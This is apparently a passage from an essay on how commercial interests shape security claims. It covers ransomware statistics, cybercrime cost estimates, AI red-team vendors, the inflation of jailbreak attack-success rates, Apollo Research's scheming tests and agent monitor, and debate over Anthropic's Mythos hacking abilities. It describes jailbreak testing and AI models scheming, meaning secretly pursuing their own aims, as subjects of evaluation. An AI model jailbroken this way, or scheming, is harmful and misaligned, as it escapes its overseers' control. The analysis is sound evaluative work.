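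The evidence that the eight groups used AI at all was also weak. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, which account for 1,707 of the 2,272 incidents, the paper cited advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. None of those advisories mentions AI, according to Gooding (2025), who writes for the security vendor Socket. For Akira, the paper cited a web page whose headline warned that the group was poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which could not show what it had done in 2024. The strongest evidence was for Funksec, which researchers at the security vendor Check Point had described as apparently relying on AI. Funksec's 74 incidents are 2.6% of the total.

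The wording grew stronger as the figure was repeated. One passage attributes the incidents to "threat actors utilizing AI", but the executive summary says that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) said the researchers had been "able to determine" that AI now powered 80% of attacks. In September, Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) repeated the figure in the trade press and said it came from comprehensive, real-world data.

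Security researchers objected in October. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called the paper "almost complete nonsense" and pointed out that it described the malware Emotet, which he considered long dead, as driven by AI. Marcus Hutchins said that he had laughed at the title and then laughed harder at the method, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). The paper also cited WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 outbreaks that spread by ordinary automated means, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

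Critics also complained that the paper did not disclose advisory roles linking its MIT side to Safe Security. The title page lists all four authors' employers, so readers could see that the company had taken part. They were less likely to notice that a passage recommending AI-driven "risk quantification" cites a Safe Security blog post about how the company's product was transforming the field.

MIT Sloan took the paper down and said it was updating it after recent reviews. Techzine reported that it also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it and that companies could prepare now. This is a much more modest position than the paper's. Siegel was conceding that nobody yet had a way to measure that use, although the paper had given a figure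 for it to two decimal places. In January 2026 the centre and two partners won a €700,000 grant for a project whose aims include distinguishing AI-driven threats from conventional ones, according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #62* (2026).

The withdrawal doesn't mean that AI attacks were imaginary. In January 2026, experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been incremental, and that criminals still relied mainly on phishing, stolen credentials and known vulnerabilities because these worked. Later that year, the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) called AI a turning point for the field. The 80% figure was not a good reason for a company to buy better defences in 2025, though a company that did so may now be glad to have them.

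In February 2011, the British Cabinet Office and Detica, a security firm owned by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, estimated that cybercrime cost the United Kingdom £27 billion a year, or about £435 per resident. Businesses supposedly bore £21 billion of this, including £9.2 billion from theft of intellectual property and £7.6 billion from industrial espionage. Those two items made up 62% of the total.

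They were also the two that Detica was least able to measure. Companies often don't know that someone has copied their designs, and those that do rarely announce it. Detica acknowledged that nobody could measure with any confidence what proportion of intellectual property was stolen. It estimated the losses by making assumptions about how attractive each industry's secrets were and how likely thieves were to obtain and exploit them. Doubling the assumed share of secrets stolen would double the estimated loss.

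The estimate met so much scepticism that the Ministry of Defence asked a group of academics for a better one. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Ross Anderson and seven co-authors distinguished between what criminals take, what victims lose, the indirect costs to society and the cost of defence. They also separated old crimes that had moved online, such as tax and welfare fraud, from crimes that exist only because of the internet. They declined to add everything up because people would quote the total without its caveats.

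Anderson and his co-authors arrived at very different figures from Detica's. Tax and welfare fraud cost the typical citizen hundreds of pounds a year, and payment card fraud a few tens of pounds. The new internet crimes directly took only tens of pence per citizen, but the indirect costs and defence spending were at least ten times as much. One botnet, a network of hijacked computers, sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than a billion dollars on stopping spam. Anderson and his co-authors concluded that governments should spend less on anticipating cybercrime, with products such as antivirus software and firewalls, and more on catching and jailing the criminals.

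Detica, a firm that sold cyber defences, estimated in a 2011 report with the Cabinet Office that cybercrime cost the UK £27 billion a year. Intellectual property theft and espionage made up £16.8 billion of that. "Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime", a 2012 paper by Ross Anderson and colleagues, left both out because it found no reliable figures for them. Their true cost may have been far below £16.8 billion or even above it, so the paper didn't prove Detica wrong, but it showed that most of the £27 billion had no measurement behind it. The paper also recommended spending less on defences such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals, which a firm that sells defences would be unlikely to recommend.

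Asking victims what they lost seems an obvious improvement on assumptions, but surveys have a weakness that Herley and his Microsoft colleague Dinei Florêncio explained in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). To estimate a national loss, a researcher adds up the losses that the respondents report and scales the sum up to the population:

national loss = (population ÷ number of respondents) × sum of reported losses

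If a survey has 1,000 respondents and covers a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate, and a claim of $7,500 adds $1.5 billion.

Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 respondents lost nothing, nine lost $200 each and one claims to have lost $50,000. The nine add $360 million to the estimate and the one adds $10 billion, so one person's answer accounts for more than 96% of the total. That person may have misremembered, counted a bad investment or typed an extra zero. In an opinion poll of the same size, one false answer would move the result by a tenth of a percentage point.

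Mistakes in a loss survey also don't cancel out, because people can overstate their losses by any amount but can't report losing less than nothing. A bigger survey doesn't necessarily help. With 10,000 respondents, one false claim of $50,000 adds only $1 billion to the estimate. But if one respondent in every thousand makes such a claim, the ten false claims together add the same $10 billion.

In a 2006 FTC survey of identity theft, two people gave answers that would have added about $37 billion to the estimate, more than all the other respondents combined. Researchers must decide whether to keep such answers, and those whose employers sell protection have a reason to keep them. Even a researcher with no such interest can get this wrong, because a few victims do lose enormous sums, and deleting every large answer would bias the estimate downwards. Florêncio and Herley also worked for a company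 that sells security products, but readers can check their argument without trusting them because it is simple arithmetic.

### Threats that firms choose to write about

Security firms also publish reports on particular hacking groups, describing whom they attack and how. Journalists, academics and governments rely heavily on these reports. Even if each report is accurate, the collection may mislead, because the firms choose which attacks to investigate and which investigations to publish.

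In *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2020), Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay compared 629 reports from commercial firms with 71 from independent research centres to see how often each group covered attacks on civil society, such as campaign groups, journalists and dissidents. Only 82 of the commercial reports, or 13%, discussed a threat to civil society, and fewer still made one their main subject. The independent centres concentrated on such threats. The researchers concluded that commercial reports favour sophisticated attacks on prominent victims and serve as advertising as well as intelligence. Campaign groups can rarely afford expensive security products, so a report about attacks on them attracts few customers.

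Selective reporting could distort readers' view of who gets hacked. Suppose there are 1,000 hacking campaigns, half against companies and governments and half against civil society. If firms publish reports on 40% of the first group and 4% of the second, readers will see 200 reports about companies and governments and 20 about civil society. They would conclude that about 9% of campaigns target civil society, when the true share is 50%.

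The true share is unknown, and the independent centres can't supply it because several of them exist to help civil society and so also see a selected set of attacks. Deibert founded and directs one of the best known, the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, so he has an interest in showing that such centres fill a gap. Firms may also leave out attacks on campaign groups because they never see them. Their products record attacks on their customers, who may not include any campaign groups. Counting reports can't separate the attacks firms didn't see from those they saw and chose not to publish. Either way, the victims with the least money get the least attention, so the commercial incentive here leads firms to understate a risk.

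### A true warning from people who had bet on it

On 25 August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters said that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical were dangerously easy to hack. It had also sold St. Jude's shares short, which means it had borrowed and sold them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. MedSec, a small security company, had done the research and taken it to Muddy Waters instead of to the manufacturer. MedSec received a payment for its work and a share of the profits from the trade.

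The shares closed about 5% lower that day. A 5% fall earns $400,000 on a short sale of 100,000 shares at $80 each. MedSec's reward was a contingent fee, like a bug bounty, except that nobody had to confirm the flaws first. Investors react within minutes to warnings they cannot check, so MedSec and Muddy Waters could profit from frightening the market even if the flaws later turned out to be minor.

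MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, defended the arrangement by saying that St. Jude had a record of neglecting security and would probably have ignored or suppressed a private warning. Security researchers normally tell the manufacturer first and give it time to prepare a fix before they publish. Critics said MedSec had skipped this step and alarmed patients who could do nothing about the problem, since no fix existed. Muddy Waters did leave out the technical details an attacker would have needed.

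St. Jude called the allegations false and sued both firms for defamation. Within a week of the allegations, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that part of the evidence was unconvincing. Muddy Waters had presented error messages as signs that an attack had crashed a device, but the Michigan team got the same messages from a properly working device that was not connected to a heart. Two of the Michigan researchers had founded a company that sold security for medical equipment. In October the consultancy Bishop Fox, hired by the defence, reported that its tests supported the main claims. By then, almost everyone who had publicly examined the devices had some financial interest in the subject.

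The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had no position in St. Jude's shares. On 9 January 2017 it confirmed vulnerabilities in the home transmitter that sent patients' data to their doctors. An attacker could use them to reach the implanted device and drain its battery or make it deliver incorrect pacing or shocks. St. Jude, by then part of Abbott Laboratories, released a fix for the transmitter the same day. In August the FDA approved a further update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States.

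The FDA did not confirm everything that Muddy Waters had told investors. The firm had said there was a strong possibility that St. Jude would lose close to half its revenue for about two years while it recalled and repaired its products. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by an attacker, and it advised patients to keep using the transmitter because the benefits outweighed the risk. The pacemaker update required only a short clinic visit, and the FDA advised against removing the implants.

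The finding was true, but the forecast built on it was much too gloomy, even though the same people published both on the same day and stood to gain from both. Several teams tested the vulnerabilities on devices in a laboratory within months, but no test could settle the forecast in advance, because it depended on what regulators, doctors and patients would decide to do. If a regulator had ignored the finding because it came from a short seller, patients would have been left with devices that an attacker could reach from outside their bodies.

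## AI red-team firms and AI developers that sell safeguards

Companies that test AI systems also offer free check-ups, and unlike Office Depot's, these do measure something. In 2026 Cisco, which makes network equipment and security products, released a free edition of AI Defense, its software for securing AI. A developer connects a model or an AI agent (a system that acts on its own by running code or using other programs). The software then attacks it in over 200 categories of risk, and can finish testing a model in twenty minutes. The developer gets a set of risk scores and learns, in Cisco's words, "exactly what guardrails are needed", which Cisco also sells.

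The paid edition also takes this last step, generating guardrails for the weaknesses it finds when testing a model, according to Cisco (2026). This is convenient, and customers can buy the testing without the protection. But selling both gives Cisco the same reason as the bank's tester to concentrate on failures that a guardrail can stop.

Promptfoo, a start-up founded in 2024, let developers run its testing software free on their own machines, with a cap on red teaming, and charged large companies for a fuller version, according to Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies. The Swiss start-up Lakera runs Gandalf, a free online game in which the public tries to trick a chatbot. Players' attempts have given Lakera more than 80 million attack patterns for improving the protection it sells.

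Testing firms also attack famous new models without being asked and publish the failure rates within days. This is cheap advertising, because journalists report the rates and companies that already use the models start to wonder what would protect them.

When it bought Lakera, the security vendor Check Point (2025) said that Lakera's product detected over 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of harmless messages. If a bank's chatbot receives a million messages, of which 100 are attacks, a filter with exactly those rates would catch 98 attacks and wrongly flag about 5,000 harmless messages. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much damage the attacks would do, which neither percentage measures.

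### Who bought the testers

Between 2024 and 2026, larger companies bought many of the firms that tested AI systems. Cisco completed its purchase of Robust Intelligence in September 2024 (Cisco, *Fortifying the future of security for AI*, 2024). Palo Alto Networks finished buying Protect AI in July 2025 (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). Check Point announced in September 2025 that it would buy Lakera, and later completed the deal. Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* reported an estimated price of $300 million. The security companies Cato Networks, SentinelOne and Tenable bought similar start-ups.

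Before these deals, Robust Intelligence already sold what Cisco calls the industry's first "AI Firewall" alongside its red teaming, and Lakera sold both tests and protection, so neither was a neutral tester. A start-up that depends on one filter for its revenue may even have a stronger motive to find problems than Cisco, which could survive a year of weak AI security sales and has a bigger reputation to lose.

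Acquisitions of red-team firms have given testers' employers more to sell after a test. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI*, Palo Alto Networks put Protect AI's technology into Prisma AIRS, a platform that combines red teaming with runtime protection, which is software that screens an AI system's inputs and outputs during use. Such a company can sell a product for almost any kind of flaw its testers find. The acquisitions also leave fewer standalone firms to give a second opinion, which is one of the few things that keep sellers honest when buyers can't judge the quality of what they bought.

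OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo created a different conflict. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used Promptfoo's software, often to test models from several developers. OpenAI makes some of those models and competes with the developers of the others, so it could gain if the tests were lenient on its own models or especially hard on its competitors'.

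Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep supporting a diverse range of providers and to keep the software open source. The open-source promise does more to protect users, because anyone can read, copy and change the code. If OpenAI rigged a test, a competitor could find the problem and publish a corrected version. Open code is less help if OpenAI neglects to write a test, because its engineers decide which tests to write next and outsiders can't inspect one that doesn't exist. A company that builds its agents on OpenAI's Frontier may also end up with one supplier for the model, the tests and the safeguards.

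### Why an attack success rate is easy to inflate

Testers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that made a system do what it should refuse or prevent. The name is a little misleading because testers generally count the goals they achieved, such as getting the model to help with a particular fraud, and may have made hundreds of attempts at each one (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*).

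The number of attempts matters enormously. Let *p* be the chance that one try succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if the tries are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try independently succeeds 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is about 87% (1 − 0.98^100). The chance is 18% for 10 tries and 99% for 228. A company selling a filter could therefore accurately report that attackers given 100 tries broke a chatbot 87% of the time, while the developer of the same chatbot could accurately report a failure rate of 2% per try.

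The 2% figure fits a customer who types one odd question, while 87% or higher better fits a criminal whose program sends messages all night. If the bank blocks an account after five suspicious messages, the criminal's chance of success on that account falls to just under 10%. Criminals can open more accounts, but a limit on attempts costs little, and a buyer who sees only the 87% figure is unlikely to think of it.

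The formula also only works if the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, which may not be true in practice. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests and an average success rate of 2% on the first try. If every request has a 2% chance on each try, about 87 of them will succeed at least once in 100 tries. But if two requests always work and the other 98 never do, the success rate will still be 2% after 100 tries. Converting between single-try and repeated-try rates therefore requires knowing how the chance of success varies across requests.

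In their experiments, Chouldechova and her co-authors, who mostly work at Microsoft, varied the settings that control how much a model's answers differ between attempts. Across most settings, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20%, but the rate for the best of 49 tries rose as answers became more varied, because more requests went from having almost no chance to having a small chance of succeeding.

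Researchers with nothing to sell make mistakes with these figures too. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an academic paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each request, while the older one was judged on a single final answer. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated ordinary harmful requests 50 times each, without any attack method, and got an 83% success rate on a model where the best of 17 published methods had scored 88% in another study. The plain requests clearly did well, though the five-point gap means little because the two studies used different judges.

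Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. The cheapest method is a program that searches each answer for phrases of refusal and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with an AI judge that also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing. One type of attack had a success rate of 96.0% with the phrase search and 2.7% with the AI judge. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 restated the request without answering it. In a separate experiment with 100 answers to each request, the success rate was 100% with the phrase search and 50% with the AI judge.

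The AI judge could be wrong as well, and Nguyen and colleagues are careful to say that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is at fault. The effect of a judge's errors is easy to calculate, though. If *a* is the true success rate, the rate that the tester should expect to report is

(share of real successes the judge catches × *a*) + (share of failures it mistakes for successes × (1 − *a*))

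If attacks on a system succeed 2% of the time, and a judge catches 90% of those successes but wrongly flags 10% of everything else, the reported success rate is 11.6% (1.8% plus 9.8%). About five in six of the reported successes are false. Repeated tries make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags only 1% of answers and its mistakes are independent, it will report at least one success within 100 tries for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe system.

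Careful testers can avoid much of this. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, counted a jailbreak as successful only if four of five AI judges from different companies agreed. It reported success rates of 2.7% to 8.2% for three recent Claude models.

Choosing which requests to test is the least technical way to get a high attack success rate. Chouldechova and her co-authors looked through 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged that one clearly did, two clearly didn't and seven were borderline. It is appropriate for a model to answer such questions, but each answer raises its attack success rate.

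### Cisco on DeepSeek R1, SPLX on GPT-5

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the leading American ones and had reportedly cost far less to train. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, by then part of Cisco, ran an automatic attack program on R1 using 50 requests chosen at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful tasks. Cisco reported that the attack succeeded on all 50.

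The researchers did well to use a public set of requests, choose from it at random, have people check the results and test other companies' models in the same way. But they did not state how many attempts the program made at each request. The whole exercise cost under $50. The announcement recommended that companies use "third-party guardrails", which Cisco sold.

Most headlines were about DeepSeek's 100%, but Futurism's *DeepSeek failed every security test* did mention that Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 96% in the same test. With 50 requests, that is a difference of two requests. Fifty successes out of 50 are also consistent with a true rate of 95%, so the test could not show that R1 was any worse than Llama. It did show a large gap between those two models and others. OpenAI's o1 scored 26% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36%, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests responding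 to harmful prompts*.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised the model's safety. Llama's score counts against this, since Meta got almost the same result without DeepSeek's methods. A reader commenting on Cisco's announcement offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety.

Cisco's warning about DeepSeek has held up well. In 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that attacks on a later DeepSeek model succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. Cisco had less evidence for its recommendation to use guardrails. A good filter might well have stopped most of the attacks, but Cisco's researchers hadn't tested this and published no result for R1 with a guardrail switched on.

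SPLX, another firm that sold both tests and guardrails, did test one of its own remedies. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and a day later the firm published SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), with results from more than 1,000 attack scenarios. It tried the model with no instructions from a developer, with basic safety instructions, and with "hardened" instructions that SPLX's product had written. The scores are for passing, so higher is better:

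| Instructions given to GPT-5 | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| Basic | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| Hardened by SPLX | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |

SPLX called the model without instructions "nearly unusable for enterprise", and this was the result that spread. But "business alignment" includes refusing tasks outside the chatbot's field and not recommending competitors. A model without instructions has no assigned field and no company whose competitors it should avoid recommending. Companies that build a customer chatbot nearly always give it instructions, so the second row is the natural starting point.

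Compared with that row, SPLX's own instructions raised the scores for security and business alignment but lowered the safety score, and the overall score fell by two points. SPLX still said that its hardening brought GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels". A simple average of the categories would have favoured the hardened version, so the overall score must use some other weighting, which SPLX did not give. SPLX could have published a more favourable score for its own product, and its decision not to is some evidence of good faith.

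SPLX reported another odd result for GPT-4o, an older model it tested for comparison. Adding basic safety instructions cut the model's security score from 82 to 52, and SPLX did not explain why. The firm ended by offering readers a free scan and calling its runtime guardrails "indispensable", although none of the three set-ups included them.

OpenAI and Microsoft, which were both selling GPT-5, had said nearly the opposite about it. Microsoft's red team found that it had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model, and OpenAI reported over 9,000 hours of work by more than 400 outside testers and experts. Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's co-founder, told CyberScoop (*Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?*, 2025) that the two companies had probably run very specific tests that were "not industry relevant". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had used StrongREJECT, an academic test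 of resistance to such attacks. The two sides had tested different things, so both could be right about their own results, and knowing which side to trust would have told a customer little.

SPLX's figures were reported more widely than its method. The United Nations University article *AI social engineering* said that GPT-5 with basic safety measures had failed 43% of the business alignment tests, when it had passed 43%. The security company Zscaler bought SPLX three months after the GPT-5 report, according to SecurityWeek's *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX*.

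### Apollo Research and its monitor

Apollo Research has the same kind of conflict, but it tested models before it sold a product. It began as a non-profit that tested leading AI models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, which may make profits for its investors but must weigh them against a stated public purpose. It now also sells Watcher, which monitors AI agents.

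Apollo Research (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. Demand for its research and testing was outgrowing what a non-profit could supply. Safety tools were far behind where they needed to be, and catching up would take more money. Apollo also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it. It raised money from a group of investors led by the venture firm 50Y and bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer.

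Apollo put the product work in a separate team and said that philanthropy would continue to pay for some of its research and governance. It also reserved board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting that very powerful and dangerous AI may arrive soon. Mission directors have one of the board's three seats and will have two if it grows to six. The other directors could therefore outvote them unless they have some further power, and Apollo announced none.

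Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, defended the idea of safety businesses in a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). (He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that could carry out research projects that would take a human expert six months or more.) His argument depends on what he calls transfer, meaning that a monitor built to catch ordinary failures might, with some changes, also catch rare and dangerous ones. A bank, for example, would buy a monitor to stop its agents from leaking data or deleting files, though few banks worry about scheming. He also argues that thousands of paying customers would expose the monitor's mistakes far sooner than a laboratory could.

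He adds that automated safety research could make good use of $10 million to $100 million of computing in 2026 or 2027, and that investors usually provide such sums faster than charities. If safety is going to be a big industry anyway, he would like people who worry about extreme risks to run some of it.

Hobbhahn warns that a firm selling safety tests to AI developers may find that the developers pay more for tests of what their models can do, and may drift into helping them build more powerful systems. He calls this "getting pulled sideways". He also worries about motivated reasoning, including his own, because somebody can always argue that profitable work outside safety will help safety in the end. He thinks safety products are a good idea only if the products that sell also make AI safer. He considers monitoring the most likely to meet this condition, but says nobody has yet verified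 this in practice.

These worries are mainly about what Apollo will work on, but readers of its test results have a different concern. A finding that AI agents deceive their users now makes Apollo's monitor for AI agents easier to sell, while a harsh report on a developer's model might annoy a company that Apollo needs for access to models and may want as a customer. The separate product team helps somewhat with the first problem. Kokotajlo's seat probably doesn't, because it protects the mission from the profit motive, and an alarming result could serve both the mission and profits.

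Apollo's best-known findings on scheming date from late 2024, before it had a product to sell, though it had said publicly in 2023 that it might become a company. Other researchers can also repeat a test for scheming if they have the model and the instructions. It is harder for outsiders to check how often agents scheme in ordinary use, and a company that monitors thousands of agents will know much more about this than its readers.

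### Developers that warn about their own models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. Anthropic started Project Glasswing instead of putting the model on general sale. The project limited access to a few major technology companies, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using its models to find and fix flaws in their software.

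Anthropic's position is more unusual than that of a firm selling filters, because the same product is both the danger and the remedy. Anyone who believes that Mythos can break into almost anything has a reason to want it for their own defense. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that large companies and governments were soon "clamoring" for such models. Cisco advertised that it would use Mythos to attack customers' AI systems as part of AI Defense, so Anthropic's warning about the model also became a selling point for Cisco's guardrails.

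However, Anthropic gave up sales by keeping the model from most of its customers. A company that only wanted publicity could have issued the same warning and sold the model to everyone. Whatever the motive, the restriction also suited Anthropic because very few outsiders could check the claims.

People had accused Anthropic of profiting from alarm well before this. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes regulation in its own favour. On this theory, Anthropic frightens governments into adopting rules that it can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't.

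The technology journalist Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it". He also noted that the accusation was convenient for some of Anthropic's competitors and for people in the White House who wanted AI to advance faster. Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks AI is extremely dangerous, agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere but called the company hypocritical for building the technology it warns about and gaining from presenting safety as a problem it can solve.

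Albergotti is probably right that Anthropic's founders are sincere, but that answers only half of Sacks's accusation. Sincere people can overestimate a danger, particularly when their colleagues have little reason to correct them, and a rule can favour Anthropic whatever its founders believe. The accusation would be easier to assess if Sacks named particular rules and showed what they would cost Anthropic and its competitors.

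The claims about Mythos were more specific than Clark's warnings, and within two months there was a fair amount of evidence about them. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that many security specialists had reacted more calmly than governments. By then the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarming video about the model, reconsidered it in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and put himself at "50/50".

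Organizations with no product to sell took the danger seriously. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, and its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. In February the institute had estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Uren (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued their own warning about AI and cyber threats in June.

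The most useful review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI carried out in June. It separates discovering a flaw in software from exploiting it, which means working out how to use a known flaw to crash a program or take control of it. Anthropic had mentioned the two abilities together.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into a single scale and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Some people had called the two models equal based on results from an early version of Mythos, or from tests so easy that both models scored close to full marks. Several of the scores came from the developers, but the British institute's simulated attacks were among the tests on which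 Mythos improved most.

The evidence on discovery was much less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The organisations had also begun spending far more on the search, so Mythos may not explain the increase. If an older model finds one serious flaw for every $20,000 of computing, it will find 5,000 for $100 million without any improvement.

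Reports from users were mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos was as good as an elite security researcher. Palo Alto Networks said the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it sells protection against attackers who use such models. AISLE, a start-up with its own AI tools for finding flaws, claimed that even small free models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. AISLE would benefit if customers decided they did not need Mythos.

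The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, had less at stake. Developers had already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. The maintainers did appreciate the low number of false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this low number may be the model's main practical advantage in discovery, because people waste less time on flaws that aren't real.

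Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities weren't just hype, and that wide access to them would force companies to fix software flaws much faster. It could not say how much better Mythos was at finding flaws for the same money. Someone could measure this by giving Mythos and an older model the same budget and the same unexamined code, then having people who work for neither developer count the real flaws each model found.

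## What disclosing a conflict of interest does and does not achieve

Disclosure is the least disruptive remedy for a conflict of interest. The tester can go on selling its filter, and readers can decide for themselves how far to trust the report. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* (2011) that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure and some include nothing else. They and their co-authors have also run many of the experiments on whether disclosure works, and the results are worse than its popularity suggests.

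### What a useful statement contains

The broker Charles Schwab has used a notice saying that the firm, its staff and its consultants may hold positions in the securities it writes about, and may do other business with the companies concerned. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, quotes the notice as an example of boilerplate. The notice applies to every recommendation the firm makes, so it can't help an investor judge any one of them.

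A useful disclosure statement is specific to the report. It states who paid for the test and on what terms, what the tester sells that bears on the findings, and whether the people involved own shares in the tested company or have relatives there. It also covers who could change the report before publication, what access the tester requested but didn't get, and any other business between the two companies. Complaints about undisclosed advisory roles behind the Safe Security ransomware paper showed that one omission can undermine the rest of a statement.

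For the bank's chatbot, the statement might read:

> The bank paid the tester a fixed fee of £12,000, whatever the results. The tester sells the filter that this report recommends. It costs £33,000, and the tester would earn about £20,000 more from that sale than from changing the chatbot's settings. The filter would have stopped 48 of the 50 failures, but not the two leaks of account data. No one who worked on the test has shares in the bank or a close relative who works there. The tester has had no other contract with the bank in the past three years. The bank read a draft and corrected two errors of fact, but had no right to change the findings or ratings. The bank refused to show the tester the code that connects the chatbot to the customer database, so there may be other leaks that this test could not find.

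Few vendors would volunteer their margin, and the bank could manage without it. The sentences about the 48 failures and the two leaks matter more, because the bank can learn from them which results the tester had a reason to emphasise.

In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) asked economists and members of the American public how far they believed a finding in economics research, then revealed a conflict of interest and asked again. Trust fell by 28% on average. The size of a payment made little difference, with a $10,000 consulting fee cutting trust by 37% and a $1 million fee by 44%. Control over the paper mattered more. Trust fell by 52% if the company that supplied the data could review the results, and rose by 12% if the company had waived that right. Security buyers may react differently, but a tester whose client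 could not alter the report should probably say so near the top.

### Warned readers who did worse

Working out what to believe is harder than saying that one trusts a report less. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students estimate the value of jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own guess. They earned more the closer they came to the true value.

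In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only one of these two groups disclosed this incentive. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
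| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

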